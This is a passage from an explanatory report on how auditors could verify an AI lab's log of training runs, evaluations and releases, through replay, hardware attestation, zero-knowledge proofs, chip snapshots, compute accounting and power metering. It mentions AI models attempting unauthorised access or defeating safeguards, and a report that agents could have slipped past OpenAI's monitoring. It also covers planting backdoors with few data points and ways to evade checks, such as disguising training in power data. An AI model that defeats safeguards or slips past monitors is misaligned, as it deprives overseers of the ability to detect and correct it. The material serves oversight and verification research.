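In R7, by contrast, the lab used more data than it declared. The memorisation test can't detect this because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared examples. Large additions can still show up in the weights. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch, or 5% of computer code, the weights moved suspiciously far, and repeating the stretch confirmed the mismatch. But a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, and so would a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour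 that a particular input triggers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a few data points are enough to plant one.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that Choi and colleagues tested attacks one at a time, not in combination. Their method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training, so the lab can't calculate a seed from that data in advance. The verifier needs similar hardware and access to the lab's data, weights and code, which a lab would probably grant only on its own premises.

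### How many stretches should an auditor repeat?

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how well random sampling works. In its design, the trainer posts a full description of the run to a tamper-evident ledger before starting. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to that pass's checkpoints with a Merkle root. The verifier then reruns ten randomly chosen stretches of 50 steps. A separate statistical check compares figures from every step, such as the size of the adjustments, with those from a reference run that the verifier trains.

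The main experiment covered 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small network. Some runs were honest, while others had sabotaged adjustments, corrupted data or a fabricated final part. SciCheck scored between 0.906 and 0.976 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cheating and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. SciCheck rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs and caught all the sabotage and data corruption, both of which affected every step.

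Partial fabrication was harder to catch. If a share s of the run is fake and the verifier checks k random stretches, the chance that all of them are genuine is at most

(1 − s)^k

| Share of the run that is fake | Predicted to pass ten checks | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fake, the verifier must check 29 stretches of it. The statistical check added almost nothing here, because the forger copied statistics from genuine training and no detector could distinguish the forged runs from honest ones much better than chance.

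Sampling is unlikely to catch a single bad stretch unless the auditor checks most of the run. If one stretch in a run of 1,000 contains a backdoor, checking 29 stretches gives a 2.9% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 950. An auditor can therefore use sampling to rule out wholesale fabrication, but not a small, deliberate change.

Repeating the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds, but the full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. The verifier also uses that run to set the tolerance, so dropping the statistical check would not save all of that computation. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger or test forgers who adapt to the check.

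If the trainer sees during the run which stretches the verifier has drawn to check, it can safely fake everything after the last draw. The verifier must also confirm that each stretch starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted weights. Otherwise the trainer could commit to one run and submit a model from another.

### Replaying a run exactly

The tolerance becomes unnecessary if every repeat gives exactly the same bits. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model this way. Their software fixes the order of additions, the rounding, the random numbers and the sequence of training data, whatever hardware it runs on. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and look for an exact match. Many volunteers could together check the whole run.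 *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

With exact replay, even one undeclared example should change the result of the step that used it. But the auditor still has to choose that step to replay, and a lab that keeps its weights secret can't ask the public to help replay more steps.

Making training exactly reproducible also slows it down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. It also cuts communication speed by 64% to 89% for some ways of splitting very large models across chips. Chips also make occasional silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Some steps that a lab ran honestly would therefore fail an exact replay, and a dishonest lab could blame its hardware for a deliberate change.

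Evaluations are much easier to repeat than training. An auditor with access to 7c1e can run the same cyberattack test again. If the test has 200 questions, chance alone moves a score of 14% by about five percentage points either way, so the auditor could easily tell if the model really scores 34%.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shift most of the work to the trainer. A small program on the trainer's own machines records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every step, replays random steps, and signs the results into an append-only chain that the verifier can check with little computation. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter the signing program, which its designers protect by scrambling the code. This is a strong assumption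 for an AI lab, because it has skilled engineers and full control of the machines.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

Remote attestation moves the signing into the chip. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The process works roughly like this:

1. As the software loads, the processor hashes it. This hash is called a measurement.
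2. The program runs and hashes the files it reads and writes, such as a dataset and a checkpoint.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, and with it the hashes or a key that the program uses to sign them. The manufacturer vouches for the hardware's own key.
4. The lab puts the signed statement in the log.
5. An auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of a program that the auditor has inspected.

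If the lab had used an attested program for R7, the signed statement would have covered the hacking exercises along with the rest of the data. To leave them out, the lab would have had to change the program, which would have changed the measurement. But a measurement only identifies the software, so somebody still has to read the code and decide whether it does what the lab says.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a prototype at Intel that connects attestation to a transparency log. It runs each stage of a model's development inside Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment for whole virtual machines. As in Sharif's draft, the signed record of each stage includes the hash of the previous record. The log is a modified version of Rekor, a public log for software signatures, and it checks the signatures and measurements before accepting a record.

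Two case studies used the prototype. One took BERT, a small language model, from fine-tuning to deployment. The other fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, and recorded its settings and training progress. In preliminary tests, the prototype added less than 8% to training time, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues argue from the prototype's design that it would expose tampering, but they don't describe any attempts to tamper with either model. They also say that support for attesting GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in large training runs, is still a problem.

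*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by making the training platform the trusted party. Customers can upload data, a model and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model and signs a list of everything that went into it. Producing the list took about 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, for jobs lasting between 13 seconds and four minutes. The prototype handles only simple TensorFlow tasks, and it would accept poisoned data in a valid format. The approach would suit a lab that rents computing from an independent operator, since a lab that ran the platform on its own cluster would be vouching for its own records.

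Attestation may suit evaluations better than training, since evaluations are shorter and need fewer machines. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside trusted hardware, so an auditor can verify the result without the lab handing over its model. For Heron, the signed statement would link the hash 7c1e, the hash of the test and the score. The lab couldn't then change the score from 34% to 14% by editing a results file. The same technique can show users which model is answering them, which matters more for checking releases.

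All this depends on the hardware maker and on the absence of serious flaws. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that TDX and an older Intel system, SGX, have a history of side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly. Research on such leaks continues, and *OVIG* (2026) cites a study of TDX from the same year. Spoczynski and colleagues say Atlas is not designed to defend against side-channel or physical attacks.

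This exclusion matters a great deal for an AI lab, because the lab usually has the machines in its own building or under its control. Attestation is good evidence against tampering by a remote intruder or an employee with ordinary access, but weaker evidence against tampering by an owner who can open the case and work on it for months. Anyone who extracted a signing key could produce false statements that look genuine. Auditors should therefore insist that each entry identify the chip and its firmware version. When researchers publish a new flaw, the auditors can then find the entries that relied on the affected hardware and check them another way.

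### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For R7, the lab might prove this statement: "I know a dataset with this Merkle root and starting weights with this hash, and the agreed procedure turns them into weights with hash 7c1e." The auditor would see only the hashes and the proof. The lab could keep its data, weights and perhaps even the model's design secret, and the auditor would have to trust only the cryptography and the checking software.

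*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a five-stage process. The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting weights, then draws batches in a way the verifier can check. For each step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed data and that the calculation followed the rules. Each proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the steps form a chain. The trainer then combines the proofs into one short proof, which the verifier checks.

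A proof of this kind shows that the committed dataset produced the weights, but not what the dataset contains, so it could include the hacking exercises. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer first commits to the data and weights and proves the training. An auditor can then ask for the result of a calculation on them, also with a proof. For example, the auditor could ask how many documents a public filter flags as hacking material.

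The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needs about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step that adjusts only a small set of weights added to a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a million steps would take almost eight years. They also cite an earlier estimate that proving a full training run would multiply the computation required about 500,000 times. Existing systems also prove a simplified version of the arithmetic, with different rounding from the calculation the chips performed.

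In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a blueprint that they believe would avoid both problems. The lab would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance. During training, it would log hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, while a device belonging to the auditor hashed the traffic between machines. The auditor would then pick steps at random. For each one, the lab would repeat the calculation on its own chips and prove that a random sample of the numbers was right, down to the rounding. With 4,605 samples, an error in at least 1% of the numbers would escape with a probability of about

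0.99^4605 ≈ 10^(−20)

This tiny probability applies only to the steps the auditor picks. As with ordinary replay, someone who tampers with one step out of a million would probably go undetected.

Without measurements from a working system, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the calculations repeatable, and the percentage for that comes from the much smaller test on eight chips. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029.

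The blueprint lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet proved backpropagation, the core calculation of training, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. If that is impossible, the designers would have to rethink the whole scheme. The blueprint also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. Many of today's leading models depend on at least one of these. Even a flawless proof for R7 would give auditors no information about a run that the lab never declared.

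### What each method can support today

The training experiments described here used models with up to 14 billion parameters, while frontier models can have hundreds of billions. The table therefore relies partly on judgement about which results would hold for larger models. It also assumes that the auditor can work inside the lab, with access to its weights, data and hardware.

| Claim in the log | Repeating the computation | Remote attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
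|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Partly: could expose large undeclared additions, but would probably miss a few poisoned examples | Not yet for a large run: the Atlas prototype covers small fine-tuning jobs | No |
| Code run | Partly: only for the stretches the auditor repeats | Partly: can identify software on the main processor, but GPU coverage is incomplete | No |
| Evaluation score | Yes, within the range of chance | Plausible, if the auditor trusts the hardware maker and has inspected the test software | No |
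| Resulting weights | Partly: can show that sampled stretches lead towards the logged weights, with an exact hash match only if the lab made training repeatable | Partly: can sign the hash of the output file, but not yet vouch for every chip that produced it | No |

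## Can a log show that no training run was left out?

Suppose the lab that trained Heron did another run in March, R9, which fine-tuned the model to write malware, and nobody logged it. The auditor holds a hash from every night of the month and reads every entry. All the proofs succeed, just as they would have if R9 had never run.

### Why the log alone can't reveal an omission

The lab calculates every inclusion and consistency proof from the entries in its log. If it secretly ran R9 in March and left it out, the log would be byte-for-byte identical to one from a March in which R9 never ran, and it would produce the same roots and proofs. Any test that an auditor applies to the log must therefore give the same result whether or not R9 ran, and a more sophisticated tree design can't change that.

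Gapless sequence numbers let an auditor detect an entry that someone deleted later, but not one that nobody submitted. Logging software numbers an entry when it arrives, so if the entry for training run R9 never arrives, the next entry gets the number R9 would have had, and the sequence has no gap. A verifiable map doesn't help either. The lab could use one to prove that its log holds nothing under the name R9, and the proof would be correct even if the run took place.

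Numbers help a little more if a different system assigns them before the logging step. Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and numbers each job. If the log lists scheduler jobs 5,001, 5,002 and 5,004, an auditor can ask about 5,003. This would expose an engineer who submitted R9 normally and skipped only the log entry, but not someone who could start jobs without the scheduler or reset its counter.

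So completeness needs a second source of evidence, one that the person omitting the entry doesn't control. Which sources qualify depends on who that person is:

| Who omits the run | What they probably control | Where a second source might come from |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | Their own scripts and log entries | The scheduler, colleagues |
| A cluster administrator | The scheduler, monitoring software and local logs | Meters that another team runs, cloud bills |
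| The lab's management | Nearly everything inside the company | Chip makers, electricity suppliers, cloud providers, an inspector's own sensors, staff who are willing to talk |

If the log matches the scheduler's records, the auditor has some evidence that engineers did not leave out a training run, but very little evidence that management did not.

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for collecting such evidence. It mainly covers treaties between states, but its framework also allows for inspecting a private company. It describes what an inspector would have to establish to be confident that nobody had used large amounts of AI computing against the rules.

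One approach starts by separating declared computing, which the lab has reported, from undeclared computing. For declared computing, the inspector has to confirm that each job happened as described, for example by repeating part of a training run, and that it complied with the rules. For undeclared computing, the inspector has to rule out both secret jobs on declared clusters and secret clusters, which could occupy their own buildings or part of a known data centre.

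An inspector can show that every use complies by checking that all declared uses comply and that there are no undeclared uses. But a rule-breaker needs to evade only one of the checks and will presumably choose the weakest. If an inspector has a 95% chance of catching a secret job on a known cluster but only a 30% chance of finding a secret cluster, the whole system has about a 30% chance of catching a lab that can build a secret cluster.

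A lab could also split a forbidden run between a known cluster and a secret one, keeping each part just under the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit, so that two undetected parts can't add up to a violation.

The framework covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months. R9 could be far smaller.

### Evidence from chips, external devices and staff

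Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of evidence. One uses features built into the chips, two use external devices, and three rely on people. In principle, a full version of any one could cover both declared and undeclared computing, so a flaw in one wouldn't ruin the whole system. Nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job the chip runs, and Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to stop the lab from deleting a certificate or declining to make one. An auditor would then check the certificates against the log and find that R9's had no matching entry. To address secret clusters, chips could slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new licence. That would give whoever issues the licences a lot of power, so Baker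 and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

As with remote attestation, the lab's physical control of the chips weakens this evidence. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so fixing one might mean replacing millions of chips.

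External devices avoid some of these problems because an inspector can add them to existing machines and choose who makes them. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors measure physical quantities such as power or temperature. The most thorough taps would capture everything the chips send each other, but installing them would require redesigning the hardware next to the chips.

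*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler place to monitor, the link between the data centre and the outside world. An inspector's device hashes and timestamps all traffic in both directions, and the lab must later show that its declared jobs account for it. The inspector keeps only the hashes, so the lab's data can stay private until a check. Moving R9's training examples in or its weights out would presumably expose the run, since no declared job would account for that traffic. The method doesn't address secret clusters.

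A lab's staff are the only source of evidence that needs no new hardware. The published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, not counting Microsoft's staff. The list for Llama 3 has 529, and the list for Google's Gemini has 1,254. Keeping a big project out of the log would require many of its staff to stay silent.

Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes with anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular face-to-face contact with inspectors. They also suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, which for an audit log could be a list of training runs. Engineers know which runs they worked on, much as a domain owner knows which certificates it ordered, so an engineer who worked on R9 could check the list and report that R9 was missing. An OpenAI director similarly learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee, reportedly.

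Inspectors could also interview staff who hadn't volunteered anything. They might ask several engineers separately what the cluster was doing in the third week of March, then compare the answers with the log. Engineers who had agreed on a false story in advance may struggle to keep it consistent under detailed questions. The remaining source is intelligence gathering by governments, which doesn't need the lab's cooperation, but other parties would find it hard to verify the results.

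It is unclear how well any of this would work against a small group. A lab could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and a job like R9 might need only two or three. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Shavit's proposal for chips that keep their own records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might catch an unreported training run by examining a sample of chips. The proposal combines records on the chips, records in the data centre and a register of who owns each chip.

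The firmware on each chip (built-in software that controls the hardware) interrupts the work at random moments and takes a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. The firmware hashes the piece and stores the hash where no other software can write. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and the chip can't continue until the server replies. The timing must be random because a lab that knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot.

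The lab keeps a "training transcript" in the data centre for every run, similar to a proof-of-learning record. When an inspector finds a snapshot hash on a chip, the lab must produce the piece of weights that matches the hash and a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspector then has parts of the training repeated under conditions that keep the data confidential. This check carries the same risk of forgery as proof-of-learning.

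Inspectors can pick chips at random only if they have a full register of them. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so Shavit thinks authorities could track each chip from the factory onwards. The inspector first compares a chip's serial number with the register to confirm that the lab still has the chip and hasn't secretly sold it. The inspector then reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering.

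An audit log would fit easily into this scheme. Every snapshot should match a run in the log, but a snapshot from R9 wouldn't. The lab could log an invented run afterwards to explain the snapshot, but an auditor who already held a hash of the March log would see that the entry was new.

Shavit presents the proposal as a design with open problems, some of them serious. The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies between programs. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific software, which is not easy to distinguish from training. Shavit therefore expects some chips to be exempt, in which case the inspector can draw conclusions only about the chips the lab agrees to have monitored. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

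### How many chips would an inspector have to check?

Let x be the share of the lab's chips that took part in the hidden run, and q the share of those chips that kept a usable trace. A chip picked at random then exposes the run with probability xq. As with randomly chosen stretches of training, the chance that n chips all miss it is

(1 − xq)^n

For a 95% chance of success, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

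n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − xq)

If the hidden run used 1% of the chips and each of those chips kept a trace, xq is 0.01 and the inspector needs to check 299 chips. That is manageable, and the number is about the same for a fleet of 20,000 chips as for one of two million, provided the run used 1% of them.

The number rises quickly when the run is smaller or traces are missing:

| Share of chips in the hidden run | Every chip kept a trace | Half kept a trace | One in ten kept a trace |
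|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

These figures are rounded and assume a very large fleet. In a smaller one, the inspector would need to check somewhat fewer chips. If half the traces were missing and the inspector, not knowing this, stopped at 300 chips, the chance of finding a run that used 1% of the fleet would be 78%. If only one chip in ten kept a trace, the chance would be 26%.

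Traces can be missing even if nobody tampers with anything, because a short run may end before the firmware takes a snapshot. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, at random times, the probability that it takes at least one in t days is

q = 1 − e^(−ft)

Shavit's examples use one snapshot every ten days, so f is 0.1. A chip that works on a hidden run for 30 days has a 95% chance of keeping a trace. The chance falls to 50% for a week and about 10% for a day. More frequent snapshots would raise these chances, but each one briefly stops the chip, and the other chips in the run may have to wait for it.

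Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run spread over that year. If the owner had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations would take only 60 inspections. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300, or nearly a quarter of the fleet, because ten H100s could finish it within the year.

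These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the limit the inspector is enforcing. A snapshot from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, since the lab could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. An auditor checking only whether the run is in the log can use a snapshot from any point in the run, because any snapshot from an unlogged run is evidence of an omission.

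### Accounting for a month of computing

In compute accounting, the auditor adds up the compute used by the declared jobs and checks how much capacity is left for a hidden run.

Suppose a lab has a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, they can supply 14.4 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. The auditor compares this with the log:

| April | Chip-hours |
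|---|---|
| Capacity (20,000 chips × 720 hours) | 14,400,000 |
| Declared training runs | 7,900,000 |
| Declared evaluations and small experiments | 1,300,000 |
| Serving the lab's models to users and staff | 3,600,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1,100,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 500,000 |

The remainder is about 3.5% of the capacity. To see what the lab could have done with it, the auditor converts it into arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 a second at most, and a training run might reach 40% of that:

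500,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

That is more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3, but less than 1% of the 1.3 × 10^26 operations in Shavit's example run. If the other lines in the table are right, the auditor can say that no undeclared run of more than about 7 × 10^23 operations took place on this cluster in April. A lab can't prove that it left out no training runs at all, but it can support a claim limited to a specific run size, cluster and period.

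A lab could train a secret model in one month's unexplained hours, save a checkpoint and continue in the next month's. Over a year, 3.5% of this cluster comes to 8.6 × 10^24 operations. An auditor should therefore keep a running total of unexplained hours as well as checking each month.

Chip-hours could also be hidden in the other lines of the table. If the declared training runs needed 10% fewer chip-hours than the lab reported, another 790,000 would be available for secret work, and the possible hidden run would grow to about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues list some signs to look for: declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, or a detailed pattern of power use that looks wrong. But to notice a slow job, the auditor needs an independent estimate of how fast it should have run, and Baker and colleagues count that among the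 unsolved research problems. They conclude that external sensors suit situations where a fairly small undeclared fraction is acceptable.

### What power meters can detect

Auditors can use a power meter to check some of the lab's figures without relying on the lab's software. For instance, chips that were idle should have drawn little power. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that total power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

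Two studies from the autumn of 2026 used more detailed measurements. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate, exchange results and start again in step, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of training runs on a cluster that was supposed to be only serving users, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

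The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the irregular steps also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. At that rate, the 500,000 unexplained chip-hours in April would achieve only as much as about 136,000 to 259,000 chip-hours of ordinary training.

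The other study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a real GPU, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work, in this case idling and serving, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. This is encouraging because an inspector can't collect examples of every disguise in advance.

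This method depends on the inspector recording only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on the declared work, so the inspector has no hint that anything is wrong.

Both results are about finding training where there should be none, so they would suit a cluster that a lab has declared to be for serving only. On a cluster that openly trains models all month, the harder problem is to spot a smaller, undeclared run alongside the declared ones, and neither result shows whether a meter could do that.

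### Clusters that nobody declared

The April table doesn't cover chips in another building. To rule out a secret cluster, an auditor needs evidence about where chips, electricity and money go, and most of that evidence is outside the lab.

Shavit's register would show how many chips a lab had bought. Baker and colleagues similarly propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. The main difficulty is the chips that companies bought before any register existed, though inspectors might trace many of them afterwards.

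*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers how much hidden training could escape an accounting of a country's electricity. It excludes data centres that generate their own power, which is a large gap because anyone determined to hide training could use one. Combined with meters inside a declared data centre, this accounting could also limit how much power the operator could divert to a secret cluster on the site.

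A lab might instead scatter its chips over many small sites and train across them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial and purchasing records are well suited to uncovering this. It estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $441 million under one proposed set of restrictions. It compares splitting up the purchases to splitting up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules, which banking investigators already know how to detect. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence there of the others. Baker and colleagues, however, treat financial audits only as a supplement to other evidence, because people can forge documents.

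The realistic ways for a company's auditor to look for undeclared chips are to examine purchase records, as financial auditors already do, and to get confirmation from suppliers. If Nvidia's sales records showed that the lab had received 26,000 chips and the lab had declared a single cluster of 20,000, the auditor would have to find out where the other 6,000 were. The auditor has none of the powers of a national intelligence agency and couldn't survey the electricity grid.

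### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and rented chips

Fine-tuning is the hardest training to rule out because it needs so little computing. Suppose R9 used 64 chips for three days, or 4,608 chip-hours. The unexplained remainder for April could hide more than a hundred jobs of that size. Inspecting chips wouldn't do much better. With one snapshot every ten days, only about a quarter of the 64 chips would have kept a trace, and an inspector would have to check about 3,500 of the 20,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one chip with a trace.

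Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights. A snapshot of the original weights during such a run would match the declared checkpoint exactly, just as it would if the chip were only serving the model. The firmware would have to capture the extra weights as well.

For small training runs, an auditor probably has to rely on controls inside the lab and on its staff. A lab could keep the weights of powerful models in a store that logs each time someone copies them to a chip, so that a fine-tuning run can't start without an entry. This would make it much harder for an engineer to leave a run out of the log, but not for the people who manage the store.

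Reinforcement learning can take far more computing, but it is easier to disguise. Much of the computing can go into producing the answers to be scored, which is the same kind of work as serving users, so a lab could declare part of a reinforcement learning run as serving. An auditor could compare the 3.6 million chip-hours of serving with the number of requests from paying customers, but a lab's own staff and agents may account for a large share of the use, and only the lab can count that. A run that spends most of its time producing answers may also draw power less regularly than the training Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

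Snapshots would be more useful here. Shavit notes that firmware could record the weights of models that are only being served. If a chip was supposedly serving Heron all month, every snapshot should match Heron's declared weights. A reinforcement learning run keeps changing the weights, so two snapshots from different days would reveal the run, provided the lab trained the main weights and not just a small set of extra ones.

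When a lab rents computing, the cloud provider keeps its own records of the lab's use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud providers already collect much of the necessary information for billing and fraud detection. Because the provider tracks usage to get paid, its figures don't depend on the lab's willingness to report a run. An auditor could compare the chip-hours billed with those in the log. If the provider had billed the lab for 2.1 million and the log accounted for 1.9 million, the lab would have to explain the difference.

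However, the auditor has to know which providers to ask. A lab could rent chips through a subsidiary, or have a contractor do the training and deliver the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes rules, like those for banks, that would require providers to verify who their customers are, who ultimately owns them, and what they want the chips for. A provider's account is also less reliable if the provider has invested in the lab or shares its models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

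### OpenAI's monitoring of reinforcement learning runs

A lab can struggle to cover every run even with its own tools. OpenAI uses AI systems to monitor its models during training and internal use, and to alert staff to behaviour such as unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began testing it in July 2026.

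OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives a somewhat different account. It says the company's earlier monitoring focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, but acknowledges gaps among other training runs that used tools. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the system. OpenAI then required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models by late October.

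A monitor that starts automatically with each training run would produce its own list of runs, which an auditor could compare with the audit log. This might well catch a team that forgot to log a run or chose not to. But OpenAI operates both the monitor and the cluster, so matching lists wouldn't rule out an omission by the company itself. To confirm that the monitor covers "every" run, an outsider would need a count of all runs from another source. Compute accounting could at least put an upper limit on how much training that count had missed.

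In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Outsiders could not check this from a log alone, because an absence of entries for those two weeks would be equally consistent with a real pause and a secret run. Power readings wouldn't be enough to tell which had happened if other training was going on in the same buildings. An auditor would have to reconcile the declared jobs with each cluster's capacity, then work out whether the unexplained hours were enough for the run that OpenAI said it had postponed.

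## Can a log show that no release or change escaped review?

A lab can keep a training run secret by telling nobody about it. A release is harder to hide, because the people who use the model could share its responses with an auditor. An auditor can find some unlogged releases this way without inspecting chips, but others are almost as hard to find as R9, the secret fine-tuning run.

### Comparing releases with the log

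| What the lab does | What outsiders can see | What an auditor could compare with the log |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a model's weights | The file | The file's hash |
| Offers a model through an app or to other companies' software | A product name and the model's answers | The public list of models and a sample of answers |
| Runs a trial with chosen customers | Usually nothing | Contracts, bills and the customers' own accounts |
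| Uses a model internally | Nothing | Records of who loaded the weights, and where |
| Changes a prompt, filter, routing rule or setting | At most a change in behaviour | The configuration running on the servers |

(A routing rule decides which model answers which request.)

Published weights are the easiest to check. Anyone can hash the file, and the auditor can look for an approval with the same hash.

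Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, adds a public record to such releases. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, which works like this:

1. After training, the lab's software proves to Sigstore's certificate authority that it is acting for a particular developer or automated job. It receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
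2. The software signs the model and puts the signature and certificate in a public log.
3. The lab uploads the model together with the certificate and an inclusion proof.
4. Users or a model-sharing site can check all of this at any time, even after the certificate has expired.

A company can watch this log for signatures in its own name, much as a domain owner watches for certificates issued for its domain. If an insider signed a doctored copy of Heron as though the lab had released it, the lab would see an entry it didn't expect.

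An unsigned release leaves no entry, because the log lists only signatures. If an employee posted Heron's weights anonymously, or the lab skipped the signing step, a monitor would find nothing in the log, and the weights would still run. Sigstore suggests that model-sharing sites verify signatures when someone uploads a model. A site could also reject unsigned models, though people could still share them elsewhere.

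Signing doesn't help users of a model that stays on the lab's servers, since they never see the file. The auditor can list every model the lab offers and look for matching deployment entries, but a product name doesn't establish which weights are behind it. To test that, the auditor could send 500 questions to the public service and the same 500 to the logged weights, running inside the lab with the logged prompt and filters. Answers vary by chance, so the auditor would compare rates, such as how often each version refuses a dangerous request. This should expose a missing filter. It would probably miss a change that affects one answer in a thousand, since the chance that none of the 500 questions triggers it is

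0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The test is less reliable when a lab gives a new version to only some users. If the version serves 1% of users, chosen at random, the auditor needs 299 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one gets it. If the lab chooses users by country, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India, accounts registered in other countries won't get it.

### Models that only the lab uses

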